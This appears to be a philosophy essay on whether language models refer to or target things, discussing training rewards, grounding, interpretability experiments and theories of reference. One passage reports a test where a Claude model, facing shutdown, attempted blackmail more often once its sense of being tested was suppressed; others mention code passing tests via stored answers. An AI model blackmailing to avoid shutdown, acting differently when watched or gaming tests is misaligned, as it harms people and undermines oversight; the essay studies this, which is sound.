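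Even in the Kraków case, the appeal to history does not settle what the model's task is. Warsaw was the capital while the raters were working, so their approval of "Warsaw" fits both naming the present capital and naming the capital at the time of training. If the task is the second, the fine-tuned model has not failed. A defender could say that training favoured a general rule, as selection did for the honeybee's dance, and that the rule is to report how things are now. This is plausible, but few capitals change while a model is in training, so the model's history contains little that would favour one rule over the other.

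### What each kind of training rewards

Preference training usually starts with raters who see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. In the best-known method, developers use these choices to train a separate network, called a reward model, which gives each answer *a* a score *r*(*a*). In the usual version, the scores should satisfy

P(raters prefer *a* to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))),

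so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, does without the reward model and directly makes the preferred answers more probable. Neither method measures truth. An answer's truth makes a difference only if it affects what the raters choose.

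So the target could be truth or the raters' approval. Suppose raters know the answers to 90 of 100 questions and share a misconception about the other ten. A model that always gives the true answer wins their approval 90 times, while a model that always gives the answer they believe wins it 100 times. Where truth and approval differ, training favours approval. This case is harder for someone who says the target is truth than the frog's case was for Millikan, because a pellet did not feed the frog, whereas an approved falsehood changes a model's weights in the same way as an approved truth.

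Williams can fairly say that truth still caused most of the approval. Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid the difficulty in their own example by supposing that judges rank answers solely by how much truth they contain. One could add that approvals of falsehoods should not help define the target because they break the rater's instructions, but the standard would then come partly from those instructions and not just from which answers earned rewards. Helpfulness, which raters also judge, raises the same problem. A recipe's helpfulness depends on how the dish turns out, but a rater who likes the recipe has usually only read it.

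Developers also train models on problems that a program can check. The model attempts a problem many times, the program compares each final answer with a stored one or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A confident tone doesn't affect the result, though it might sway a human rater. But an attempt can pass the check and still be wrong. If somebody mistypes the stored answer to 17 × 24 as 418 instead of 408, training will reward 418. Code that is supposed to sort any list could pass three tests by returning stored answers for those three lists. These problems also tend to be about numbers and programs, so success at them is little evidence of whether a model targets the Eiffel Tower.

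Training on tool use can make success depend on a particular thing. Suppose a model has to rename a file, and a program then checks whether the file has its new name. The reward depends on the state of the file, not on what anyone believes about it, so a message claiming that the job is done gets no reward. A user's own file won't have appeared in training, but it can still be the target because it fills the role that the training files filled. A new chess position was a target for Cummins's program in the same way.

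Connecting a model to tools or a body does not alone have this effect. In SayCan, a 2022 robot system, a language model breaks down requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps, which other components carry out. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the apple played no part in shaping it. They contrast this with an agent that Hill and colleagues trained in a virtual room in 2020. The agent received the name of an unfamiliar object, such as "dax", while looking at it, and was later rewarded for picking up the dax when told to. In a recent post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, are closer to Hill's agent than to SayCan, because their training combines perception, action and success.

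A goal can also have success conditions without describing anything. Unlike a statement, which is true if it fits the way things are, a goal is met when things change to fit it. If a model is told to rename a file, its success depends on what it does to that file, but we need evidence that some internal state tracks the file's current name to show that the model also represents that name.

To compare these kinds of training, suppose that a model is still in training when Poland moves its capital.

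| Training | What earns the reward | What happens to "Warsaw" just after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | A match with what people write | It still does well, because most people write it |
| Human ratings | The raters' preference | It does well unless the raters have heard the news |
| Automatically checked answers | A match with the stored answer | It does well until somebody updates the stored answer |
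| Tool use | The state of a file or website afterwards | It fails if the task is to submit a form and the government's website now accepts only "Kraków" |

Only the website penalises the old answer without anybody first correcting a text, a belief or an answer key, although somebody had to update the website. So the later kinds of training replace text with other things that usually agree with the facts, rather than simply with the world. Success depends on those things, so we have to look at the cases where they disagree with the facts.

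### Two conditions for referential grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière give the most developed argument that training can make a text-bound model's states be about things in the world. They separate several relations that people call grounding. A word can be linked to sights and movements, to other words, to another speaker's understanding or to a store of facts, but each of these links connects one representation with another. Referential grounding connects a representation with the thing it is about. The final version of the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for it:

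- **Information:** the system's internal states stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world.
- **Selection:** a history of selection has given those states the function of carrying this information.

Text-only models can meet the information condition through testimony. Most people who think about enriched uranium have never been near any and rely on a chain of speakers and writers. A model trained on what those people wrote is another link in that chain. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) notes in discussing the argument that direct contact is therefore unnecessary, but that relations among words are not enough.

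The selection condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from its ultimate functions, which are whatever it is supposed to achieve by doing so. Stating facts correctly could be an ultimate function.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's case for such functions has changed over the years, so it matters which version a writer cites. Their April 2023 preprint relied mainly on human feedback. They argued that rewards for truthfulness give the model itself the function of producing true statements. They also suggested that examples in a prompt could set a temporary standard of success, and speculated that pre-training alone might be enough in narrow domains such as games.

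In the June 2025 revision, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on preferences for accuracy selects particular internal states because they carry information that helps the model give true answers. They also develop their speculation about pre-training into a full argument. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the descriptions. The final version appeared in February 2026, and in their blog post they still describe the argument from fine-tuning as their most straightforward and the one from pre-training as more tentative.

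Moving from models to internal states makes the conclusion more useful but harder to establish. If a model's function is to tell the truth, its false answers about the Eiffel Tower are failures, but we still don't know which of its states, if any, is about the tower. The newer argument requires that fine-tuning preserved some state because it carried information about the tower. Fine-tuning might instead have changed only how the model uses information it had already acquired by predicting text. The argument could still work in that case, because selection can give a new function to something that arose for another reason. Feathers may first have kept animals warm, and now they also function to help birds fly. But someone would have to show that fine-tuning maintained the state, not just that it didn't change it.

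The main evidence for the argument from pre-training comes from the small model trained on the moves of Othello games. Researchers changed its activations to represent a disc as having switched from one player to the other, and its predictions of legal moves changed to match the altered board. So the model uses a record of the board, which it acquired only because the record helped it predict the next move.

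Othello is a special case, though, because the moves so far completely determine the position:

board = *g*(move₁, …, move*ₙ*).

A perfect record of the Othello board is therefore also a perfect summary of the text. This isn't true of Poland, whose capital can change while the text stays the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games are special, and they expect pre-training to produce states about the world only in limited domains. The Othello result shows that predicting text can lead a model to track something other than word counts, but it doesn't show that a model can be wrong when it repeats a mistake in the text.

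### Whether the raters' connection to the world is enough

In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) rejects the argument from selection. He agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but argues that theories of function are credible because they explain animals without language, which selection shaped for tasks such as feeding and fleeing. Training, by contrast, selects language models for linguistic adequacy. Where their history seems to involve the world, the connection comes through human raters, who have dealt with cities and coconuts themselves. He concludes that no test in language could distinguish real grounding from enough skill with words.

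A defender can argue from a changed version of the octopus story. Suppose that A builds whatever the octopus describes, and drops a fish into the sea only if the catapult works. The octopus still never sees a coconut, and its reward depends on A. But a plan that ignores the weight of a coconut gets the octopus no fish, so the behaviour of coconuts helps to determine which habits the octopus keeps. Dretske's pigeon also depended on somebody to arrange the grain, and this was no reason to deny that its state was about the lamp. The octopus can therefore be connected to coconuts themselves, even though A passes on the results.

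The defence is weaker if A gives out fish for any message that sounds sensible. The octopus's habits would then depend on what A finds convincing, and coconuts would affect them only by having shaped A's opinions. So the reply to Cojocariu works better for training on tasks with tested results than for training on ratings by people who have only read the answers.

Cojocariu could also point out that the pigeon saw the lamp itself, whereas a text-only model depends on people for both its information and its rewards. A physics student may depend on lectures and examiners in the same way for everything she knows about quarks, yet we do not doubt that she can be wrong about them. But she also deals directly with tables, magnets and other people. Perhaps a system can be connected to some things through other people only if it is connected to other things directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière's two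 conditions do not require this, though they admit that models differ substantially from biological systems in depending completely on human mediation.

Cojocariu goes further. He holds that organisms achieve grounding through experience, when they encounter surroundings that matter to them, and that language coordinates with this connection but cannot create it. If he is right, no change to the training would be enough by itself, not even rewards that depended on real files and real coconuts. This is the earlier doubt about whether functional theories explain aboutness at all, which we cannot resolve by examining training records.

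### Content, makers and users

A more general reason to look for alternatives to training history is that it may give different verdicts on identical models. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a model that is pre-trained and fine-tuned, and another that is only pre-trained but happens to end up with exactly the same weights. They accept that states grounded by fine-tuning in the first model would be ungrounded in the second. They use the same reasoning to answer the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, who thinks fine-tuning is too marginal to make such a difference. They reply that what gives a state its function need not be what makes a model impressive. But if Poland moved its capital, both models would still answer "Warsaw" for the same internal reasons. On Williams's account, it may be that only the fine-tuned one has failed, and nobody could discover this by examining the weights.

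One alternative is to let the content of what the model produces determine its target. After the move, the sentence "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" is false whoever or whatever wrote it, so the model seems to have got something wrong about Poland. But if ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, we could read it as false, yet the ants would not have failed at anything. Judging by content would also count some wrong answers as successes. If somebody asks for the capital of Slovakia before the move, and the model replies "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", the answer is wrong even though the sentence is true. As in Cummins's chess example, we can recognise the error only if the target is independent of the representation's content.

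The makers' intentions give a model an independent target. If a company builds a model to serve as an atlas, the answer "Warsaw" is a failure after the move even if the model has had only pre-training. We judge thermometers this way, and Shea allows a designer's purposes to take the place of selection. In a comment on the Brains Blog, Wojciech Kryszak observes that engineers also tune ordinary automatic controllers until they behave successfully, and asks what the difference is. There may be none in one respect, because a controller can also have a target. But the makers of a language model want many things at once, and their purposes concern the product, not its internal states. Nobody planned the neuron that Gurnee and Tegmark found to follow the release dates of songs and films. An intention can also have no effect on the mechanism. If a company intended its model to report tomorrow's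 lottery numbers, every wrong number would be a failure of the product, but the intention would not make any state inside the model about tomorrow's draw.

Users' norms are more flexible. A pupil who asks for the capital of Poland wants the truth. A novelist may want the answer that a badly informed character would give, and a pollster may want to know what most people would write. After the move, "Warsaw" is wrong for the pupil but may be right for the novelist and the pollster. Judging answers by users' norms fits the way people assess them and explains how one model can have many tasks. However, it also allows a model's success to change whenever its audience does. A model does not acquire states about the future just because somebody decides to treat its answers as prophecies.

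Training history can include users' norms without having this consequence. Fine-tuning rewards answers partly for doing what the prompt asked. This could give a model the general function of meeting whatever standard the prompt sets, much as a real octopus can match its skin to an unfamiliar rock. When the pupil asks for the present capital, her question would then make the present capital the target, so "Warsaw" would be an error even though it was correct throughout training. This would also help settle whether the target was the capital now or at the time of training.

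The model's function would include only the kinds of success that training had rewarded. Giving the pupil a wrong answer could therefore be a failure by the model's own standard if it had learned from raters who checked facts, but not if it had only been pre-trained. Even then, its makers and the pupil could rightly call the answer wrong.

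## When a concept is active in a model but plays no part in its task

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked a model to copy out "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. They found that this instruction led the model to represent oranges and lemons in its activations as it copied. Citrus fruits played no part in the copying task, which required only that the copy match the sentence. Experiments like this come closest to a system having an object in mind without targeting it.

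Two questions about each experiment often have different answers: whether the active concept influenced the model's later processing, and whether the concept, or the thing it is a concept of, was part of what counted as success at the task.

### Copying one thing while thinking of another

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025), Lindsey told Claude models to write a given sentence and nothing else. In one condition, Lindsey also told them to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing it. In a second condition, Lindsey told them not to think about the word.

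To measure how strongly the concept was present, Lindsey first needed a direction for it. He recorded the activation vector *h* that followed the request "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average for 100 other words:

*v*(aquariums) = *h*(aquariums) − average of *h* over the other words.

He then compared *v* with the model's activations at each token of the copied sentence, using cosine similarity:

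cos(*h*, *v*) = (*h* · *v*) / (|*h*| |*v*|).

The measure is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The same measure for words not in the prompt gave a baseline.

Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. The strength was always above the baseline in the "think" condition, and in most models it was above the baseline in the "don't think" condition too. It varied a lot between words and sentences, and often jumped at particular tokens for no obvious reason. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as an instruction. But remarks such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" produced a much smaller difference or none, so the effect did not come merely from putting the word in a positive or negative phrase.

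In older models the word was still above the baseline in the last layer, where it could push the model toward saying it. In Claude Opus 4.1 it had faded to the baseline by then and had effectively no influence on the output. Lindsey's fairly modest explanation is that the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones probably also carries some trace of any earlier word, and an instruction to think about the word strengthens that trace.

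So the word influenced later activations, but no mistake in the copying could have been a mistake about aquariums. The prompt also set a second task, which was to think about aquariums or, in the other condition, not to think about them. A model with no trace of aquariums in its activations would have copied the sentence correctly but failed to follow the instruction to think about them. In the "don't think" condition, the remaining trace is a small failure. In both conditions, success at the second task depends on the model's state, not on what aquariums are like.

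*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reports the experiment with citrus fruits. It uses a new tool, the Jacobian lens, to find a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving an activation along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, either at once or later in the text. The lens is built from the average effect of a small change at one layer on the last layer,

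*J* = average of ∂*h*(last layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, position *t*),

over a thousand texts and all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards. Applied to an activation, it gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends, on average, to make the model say.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was midway through "crookedly", "orange" topped the lens's list in a range of layers, and "lemon" was sometimes near it. In the last few layers, the list showed the end of "crookedly" instead. In another trial, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, and the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Across many trials, the target concept almost never appeared without an instruction. It appeared in a substantial share of trials when the researchers told the model to think about it, and less often when they told the model to ignore it.

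The arithmetic can be right or wrong, and "eight" would have been wrong, but concentrating on citrus fruits involves no claim about them. The clearest example of an irrelevant concept may be a word that the prompt mentions in passing, because no part of the task concerns it. According to the workspace paper, a bare mention can activate a concept almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it.

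### Injecting a concept

In the best-known part of his study, Lindsey added a concept vector *v* to a model's activations *h*, replacing *h* with *h* + *sv*, where *s* sets the strength. He told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" this way and would do so on half of the trials. He then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept. The released models never claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection.

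Most failed responses showed no sign of the injected concept, but some did. With the vector for "ocean" injected, one response denied that there was any injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had clearly influenced that answer. It was also part of what counted as success, because a correct report would have named it. But the report was supposed to describe a state of the model, so no fact about any ocean could have made it right or wrong.

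Lindsey also injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. He did this to check whether injections simply make the model say yes, and they did not. However, the model mentioned the injected concept more often as the injection strength increased. In these trials, the concept influenced the model even though it was not part of what made an answer correct.

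In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept such as "bread" over the tokens of an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either what word it thought about while reading the sentence or to repeat the sentence. At intermediate injection strengths, Opus 4.1 could do both. The same injected concept was part of the right answer to the first request but irrelevant to the second, so we can't tell from the activation alone whether an active concept matters to a task.

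Injection has a well-known predecessor in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which broke down the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet into features, directions that each tend to respond to a recognisable topic. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic reported that it was active for mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and its announcement of "Golden Gate Claude" added that the feature responded to pictures of it too. When the researchers turned the feature up, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge.

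Suppose somebody had asked this version of the model how to boil an egg, and the reply had started discussing the bridge. The feature would have influenced the reply, but no fact about the bridge bears on how to boil an egg. But if the reply said that the bridge was in Chicago, it would be wrong about the bridge. Steering gives a clear example of a concept that is irrelevant to what the user asked, but any statements the model makes about the bridge have their own success conditions.

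The feature's name may also be misleading. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that researchers name features after the inputs that activate them most strongly, and that most of the time this feature is active, the input has nothing to do with the bridge. This matters less when researchers turn the feature up, since its name fits strong activations best. But weak activation alone doesn't show that a model is representing the bridge.

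### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can acquire another's fondness for an animal from lists of numbers, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied the effect in smaller models that anyone can download. For wolves, the procedure is as follows:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves wolves and thinks about them all the time.
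2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any continuation that contains anything else, and keep 10,000 examples.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on these examples without ever showing it the instruction about wolves.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways and collect 100 answers to each.

In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% after fine-tuning, but this result depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation. The student that reached 50.4% had the same system prompt in training and in the test. When the researchers replaced that prompt with one that called the student ChatGPT, the share fell to 19.9%, and with no system prompt it was 12.9%.

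Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Subliminal learning was strongest when this addition was intermediate in size and vanished when they trained all the weights. They conclude that it is an artifact of LoRA. But Cloud and colleagues had found stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them, so the conclusion may not apply to those models.

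According to earlier work that Nief and colleagues describe, the effect depends on the few places where the teacher's preference changes which digit it would choose. The student could memorise these digits, but it seems to learn the preference that goes with them instead. The preference therefore influenced the student, although wolves were not part of the success conditions of its training, which rewarded only matching the digits.

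This is weaker evidence of having something in mind than the copying experiments provide, because the student picks up only a tendency from the teacher. That tendency may not even be specific to wolves. Students trained to prefer wolves often named the wolverine, a kind of weasel, and students trained to prefer dragonflies often liked bees.

The example also raises a difficulty for theories that assign functions by training history. Fine-tuning kept the change in the student's weights because it helped to match digits, so the change's function is apparently to match digits. If the change works by using a state that already represented wolves, that state must have acquired the function of representing wolves in pre-training. It would then have one function from pre-training and be put to another use in fine-tuning.

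### When the model does not use the concept

The workspace paper describes an experiment where the topic matters to the task but the active concept makes no difference. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. They asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage changed language partway through. For a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" in all four tasks.

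The researchers then swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now identified the passage as French, and its example of an author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected inserted French sentences. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers about language and author on essentially every trial, and had almost no effect on continuing the passage or detecting inserted sentences.

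In the continuation task, "Spanish" was active, but later processing was not causally sensitive to it. The language itself still mattered, because a continuation in French would have been a failure. The model must have been using other information about the language, which the exchange did not change. The same paper gives a more extreme example, in which a model continued a passage and broke its lines at roughly the right length, although the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked how long the lines were.

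So "the concept plays no part in the task" can mean that the model does not use the active state, or that success does not depend on the thing the state is supposed to represent. These can come apart in either direction:

| | Success depends on the thing | Success does not depend on the thing |
|---|---|---|
| **The active state affects the result** | Naming the language of a Spanish passage | Explaining how to boil an egg with the bridge feature turned up |
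| **The active state does not affect the result** | Continuing a Spanish passage | Copying a sentence about a painting with citrus fruits active |

### General function and role on an occasion

Whether the lower right case is an example of having something in mind without targeting it depends on the distinction between what a type of state is for and what one occurrence of it is doing. A smoke alarm's function is to warn of fire. It keeps this function when an electrician sets it off in a workshop to check the battery, even though nothing anyone is doing then depends on whether there is a fire. Similarly, training may have given a type of state in a model the function of representing bridges or citrus fruits, and a state of that type may then occur while the model is doing something unrelated.

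A causal theorist can say that the copying model has citrus fruits in mind without targeting them. The model's state is connected to the fruits through the word in the prompt and what people have written about them, but nothing the model does in copying can be correct or incorrect about the fruits.

The reply, as with the woman who thought of her friend while washing dishes, is that the state may have its own success conditions. If the citrus state has the function of representing citrus fruits, it can be judged by whether it does so, whatever else the model is doing. The copying experiment would then show that a model can target something irrelevant to its task, not that it can have something in mind without targeting it.

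Some of the experiments support this reply. In the workspace paper's version of the injection test, the researchers inserted the direction for "lightning" while Sonnet 4.5 was reading the question. The insertion did not make the model say "lightning" earlier in its response, but the model did say it when it came to name the injected thought. An apparently idle state can therefore be ready for use. On success semantics, such readiness is enough for a belief to have success conditions.

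A state can also be correct about something the model wasn't asked to judge. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at an invented company and learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading. The model's task did not include judging whether the company was real, but if these states meant that the situation was made up, they were correct. They also influenced what the model did. When the researchers removed a set of such directions, the share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials, up from none.

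However, "fictional" could be wrong because it applied to the situation in the emails. It is much less clear what "orange" applies to while a model copies a sentence about a painting. A fuel gauge that has been taken out of a car and left on a bench with its needle at half still has the function of showing how much fuel is in a tank, but there is no tank for its reading to be right or wrong about. In Cummins's terms, the function specifies a role that nothing fills on this occasion. The same may be true of the citrus state.

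A defender of the reply could point out that a gauge can be connected to any tank, whereas a citrus state is for representing citrus fruits wherever it occurs. This difference is real, and the state's general function may settle what it is a concept of. But that doesn't show that the state attributes any property to citrus fruits on this occasion, any more than the name "Paris" attributes one to Paris. The reply succeeds if supplying a target only means settling what a concept is a concept of, but it needs a further account of what the state is doing if supplying a target means that the state must be able to be wrong on this occasion.

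On one such account, the state's function is to register what the text is about. The bridge feature would then be wrong when researchers turn it up during a question about eggs, just as the pigeon's state was wrong when a fault produced it in the dark. But this makes the state right or wrong about the text, and the bridge matters only because people write about it.

The answer therefore depends on what function training gave the state, which none of these experiments tested. Until that is tested, it would be a mistake to infer from a feature's name that the model is targeting a bridge.

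### One bridge and bridges in general

Most of the concepts in these experiments are of kinds, such as aquariums, wolves and citrus fruits, rather than particular objects. Somebody who thinks about aquariums in general doesn't thereby have in mind the one in her dentist's waiting room, so an active concept of a kind cannot show that a model has a particular object in mind.

Lindsey also injected vectors for famous people and countries, and Opus 4.1 sometimes detected and named these too. But his grading instructions accepted a report of a closely related concept, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) grades identification in the same way. If the injected vector was for Marie Curie, a report of a thought about radioactivity might well pass. This standard is reasonable for studying whether models can notice injections, but it is too lenient to establish whether the state concerned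 Curie herself.

In the workspace paper, researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the direction for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model's answers changed to fit China. They ran 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of them, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps between countries worked most reliably. The France result is better evidence that a model represents an object than a word merely appearing in a list, because a single direction guided answers to several different questions about the country.

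But unlike France, many of the objects people think about have no name of their own that occurs throughout the training data. Suppose a user tells a model that the aquarium at her dentist's has a crack and the one at her daughter's school has a broken light, then asks it to think about the dentist's aquarium while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens could show "aquarium" whichever one she asked it to think about. To show that the model had the right one in mind, a researcher would have to find a state that differs between the two requests, replace the state from one request with the state from the other, and then ask the model what needs repairing. If the answer changed from the crack to the light, the state would be connected to one aquarium in the conversation rather than to aquariums in general.

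## Judging whether a model's words refer to an object

When a model writes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, readers take the words to refer to the tower, whatever went on inside the model. To check the sentence, they look up the tower. Philosophers distinguish what a word refers to (semantic reference) from what somebody refers to in using it (speaker's reference). Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* gives the example of a neighbour who looks at a wolfhound and says, "That deerhound is beautiful." Her word refers to dogs of another breed, but she is referring to the wolfhound. If the two kinds of reference can differ, a model's names might refer even if the model itself never refers to anything.

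Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the wider debate by what kind of semantics writers ascribe to models and what they think it depends on. He counts 16 possible combinations of answers and finds that writers have defended only five:

- Models have syntax and no semantics.
- Models capture how words relate to one another, for instance that buying a car implies buying a vehicle, but their words do not refer.
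- Their words also refer, because the structure of the models' states matches the structure of the world.
- Their words refer because the models are links in chains of communication.
- Only chatbots' words refer, because people gave the chatbots feedback.

Søgaard suspects that people who hold the first view really hold the second. He rejects the fifth because it would allow two identical networks to differ in whether their words refer. His own proposal combines structure and chains. He thinks structure explains colour words more naturally and chains explain proper names more naturally, so chains matter most when the question is about one particular object.

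### Inheriting reference from the training texts

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states and argues from Kripke's theory that the names in their output refer anyway:

1. The names in the training texts refer. People who write "Obama" belong to a chain of speakers that leads back to Obama.
2. To join such a chain, a newcomer needs something that makes her later uses of the name continue the earlier ones. A person does this by intending, when she learns the name, to use it as others do. After that, she only has to avoid forming a contrary intention.
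3. Pre-training does the same for a model, because it adjusts the model to use words as the texts use them.
4. The names in the model's output therefore refer to whatever they referred to in the texts.

Kripke required an intention because people can put a name to a new use. He imagined hearing the name "Napoleon" and deciding to give it to his pet aardvark. Koch argues that the requirement only serves to exclude such cases, so a system that cannot produce them does not need the intention. He extends the argument to words such as "gold" and "tiger", whose reference speakers pass on in much the same way.

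But models do produce such cases. Suppose a user writes that she has named her aardvark Napoleon and asks what he eats. The model answers that Napoleon will want ants and termites. "Napoleon" here plainly refers to the aardvark, though nearly all uses of the name in the model's training texts referred to the emperor. Koch allows that a model can pick up a name from a user's message, so he can get this case right. But then training alone does not ensure continuity, and something about each occasion of use has to determine which chain the name belongs to.

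Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen had already defended a similar conclusion in 2024. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) gives a version of their example, in which Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, but when Lucy repeats the claim, her mistake is about Peano, like the mistake about Columbus in Kripke's example. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that people can use a name with its usual reference simply because they acquired it from a community that uses it that way. They argue that a model also receives more than the bare shapes of words, because the words in its training texts have histories of use. They think that if reference requires any intention, it is only a very general one to be part of a linguistic community, and they see no clear argument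 that models have this intention or that they lack it. Koch's proposal about training is meant to avoid the need to settle that question.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think existing theories of reference include accidental features of human communication, and that we should set these aside before applying the theories to machines. They keep Evans's idea of a dominant source but remove the speaker's mind, including beliefs and interests, from the theory. On their version, a system can denote an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a body of information the system received in training. For language models, Koch suggests that this information could be statistics about the words that surround a name.

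Leaving out the speaker's interests makes the rule simpler, but it then gives the wrong result for common names. In an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a famous boxer is the dominant source of what a model has stored under "Muhammad". The simpler rule would imply that when the model tells a different Muhammad his credit score, it is talking about the boxer.

Søgaard worries that views based on causal history are too permissive. If history is all that matters, a model that completed its training but learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would qualify. He also imagines two models that complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it associates doors with slamming and the other because it associates them with Benny. Both have read the same texts, so their histories give no reason to say that the first understands the sentence better. This is a good objection to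 inferring understanding from history, but it matters less for reference, because the word "door" still refers to doors when a child recites a memorised sentence without understanding it.

### What the language contributes

The child's case fits a distinction that Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, takes from David Kaplan. Words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them in subjectivist semantics, and from the language, regardless of what their users think, in consumerist semantics. Pepp holds that human language involves both, but that a model's text has only consumerist meaning. She thinks people who call that meaning an illusion have considered only the subjectivist kind.

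Jumbly Grindrod also argues that we should judge a model's output by theories of language rather than theories of mind. He uses Evans's distinction in *The Varieties of Reference* between producers, who know a person and call him by his name, and consumers, who have merely picked the name up. When consumers use the name, it refers to the person the producers know. A model could be a consumer of nearly every name it uses. Grindrod also draws on Millikan, who holds that words have functions much as organs do. People keep repeating "Aristotle" because it lets them exchange information about Aristotle, and a copy of the name has this function wherever it appears. On this view, the word targets Aristotle even if the model targets nothing.

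Green tries to show that a model's output consists of words. He relies on what J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is producing an expression in a way that is sensitive to its grammar. Someone could say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. Their words would still mean that the dog barks, and they would be true or false. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of the same letters would not form words, because grammar had nothing to do with how it fell. Since language models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings. His argument also covers words such as "not" and "every", which nobody introduced by naming something.

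Green thinks Koch is wrong to say that models use words exactly as they are used in the texts the models learned from. Green argues that models calculate with vectors, cannot see that a beach ball is red, and may be unable to apologise or warn. Koch answers in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he meant only that models continue the same naming practices, whatever the mechanism. Koch's reply seems right, since a person who was unable to apologise could still use names.

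Koch then argues that phatic acts require intentions after all. His first example is a competent English speaker who coughs and makes a noise exactly like "go", but has not said a word. Green can explain this without intentions, because grammar played no part in producing the cough. Koch's second example is better. Suppose he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and, unknown to him, somebody really has this name. He clearly hasn't referred to that person, although his grammar is fine. Sensitivity to grammar can explain why a string is a name, but not why it names one person rather than another. To explain that, Green needs a history like the one Koch describes.

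Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that the chain reaches the model, but thinks the model's output can be true or false because of what its designers intended. Some critics think we read meaning into a model's text, much as the politician Daniel Webster did when he interpreted the Old Man of the Mountain, a rock formation in New Hampshire that looked like a face, as a sculpture by God with a message for humanity. In a draft of the paper, *Does ChatGPT refer?* (2025), Wheeler answers that a model, unlike the rock formation, has a function in Millikan's sense, which is to produce true sentences relevant to particular queries.

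This explains why a false answer about Aristotle is a failure, but it is less clear how it could explain whom the answer is about. The designers never considered most of the names their model uses, so their intention to produce truths has to be general. But whether "Aristotle was born in Stagira" is true depends on whom "Aristotle" refers to, and people's practice of using the name determines that, not the designers' general intention. So Wheeler's account seems to need the public language, even if he is right that the model is not a further link in the chain.

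### The argument that the output means nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject all these accounts. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on some occasion only if suitable intentions determine that meaning.
2. Language models do not have such intentions.

They conclude that what models produce has no literal meaning. To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally interprets her as saying that this kind of bat is stuck there. Yet most people would judge that what she said was false. Her intention seems to determine what "bat" meant, even though a more likely interpretation was available.

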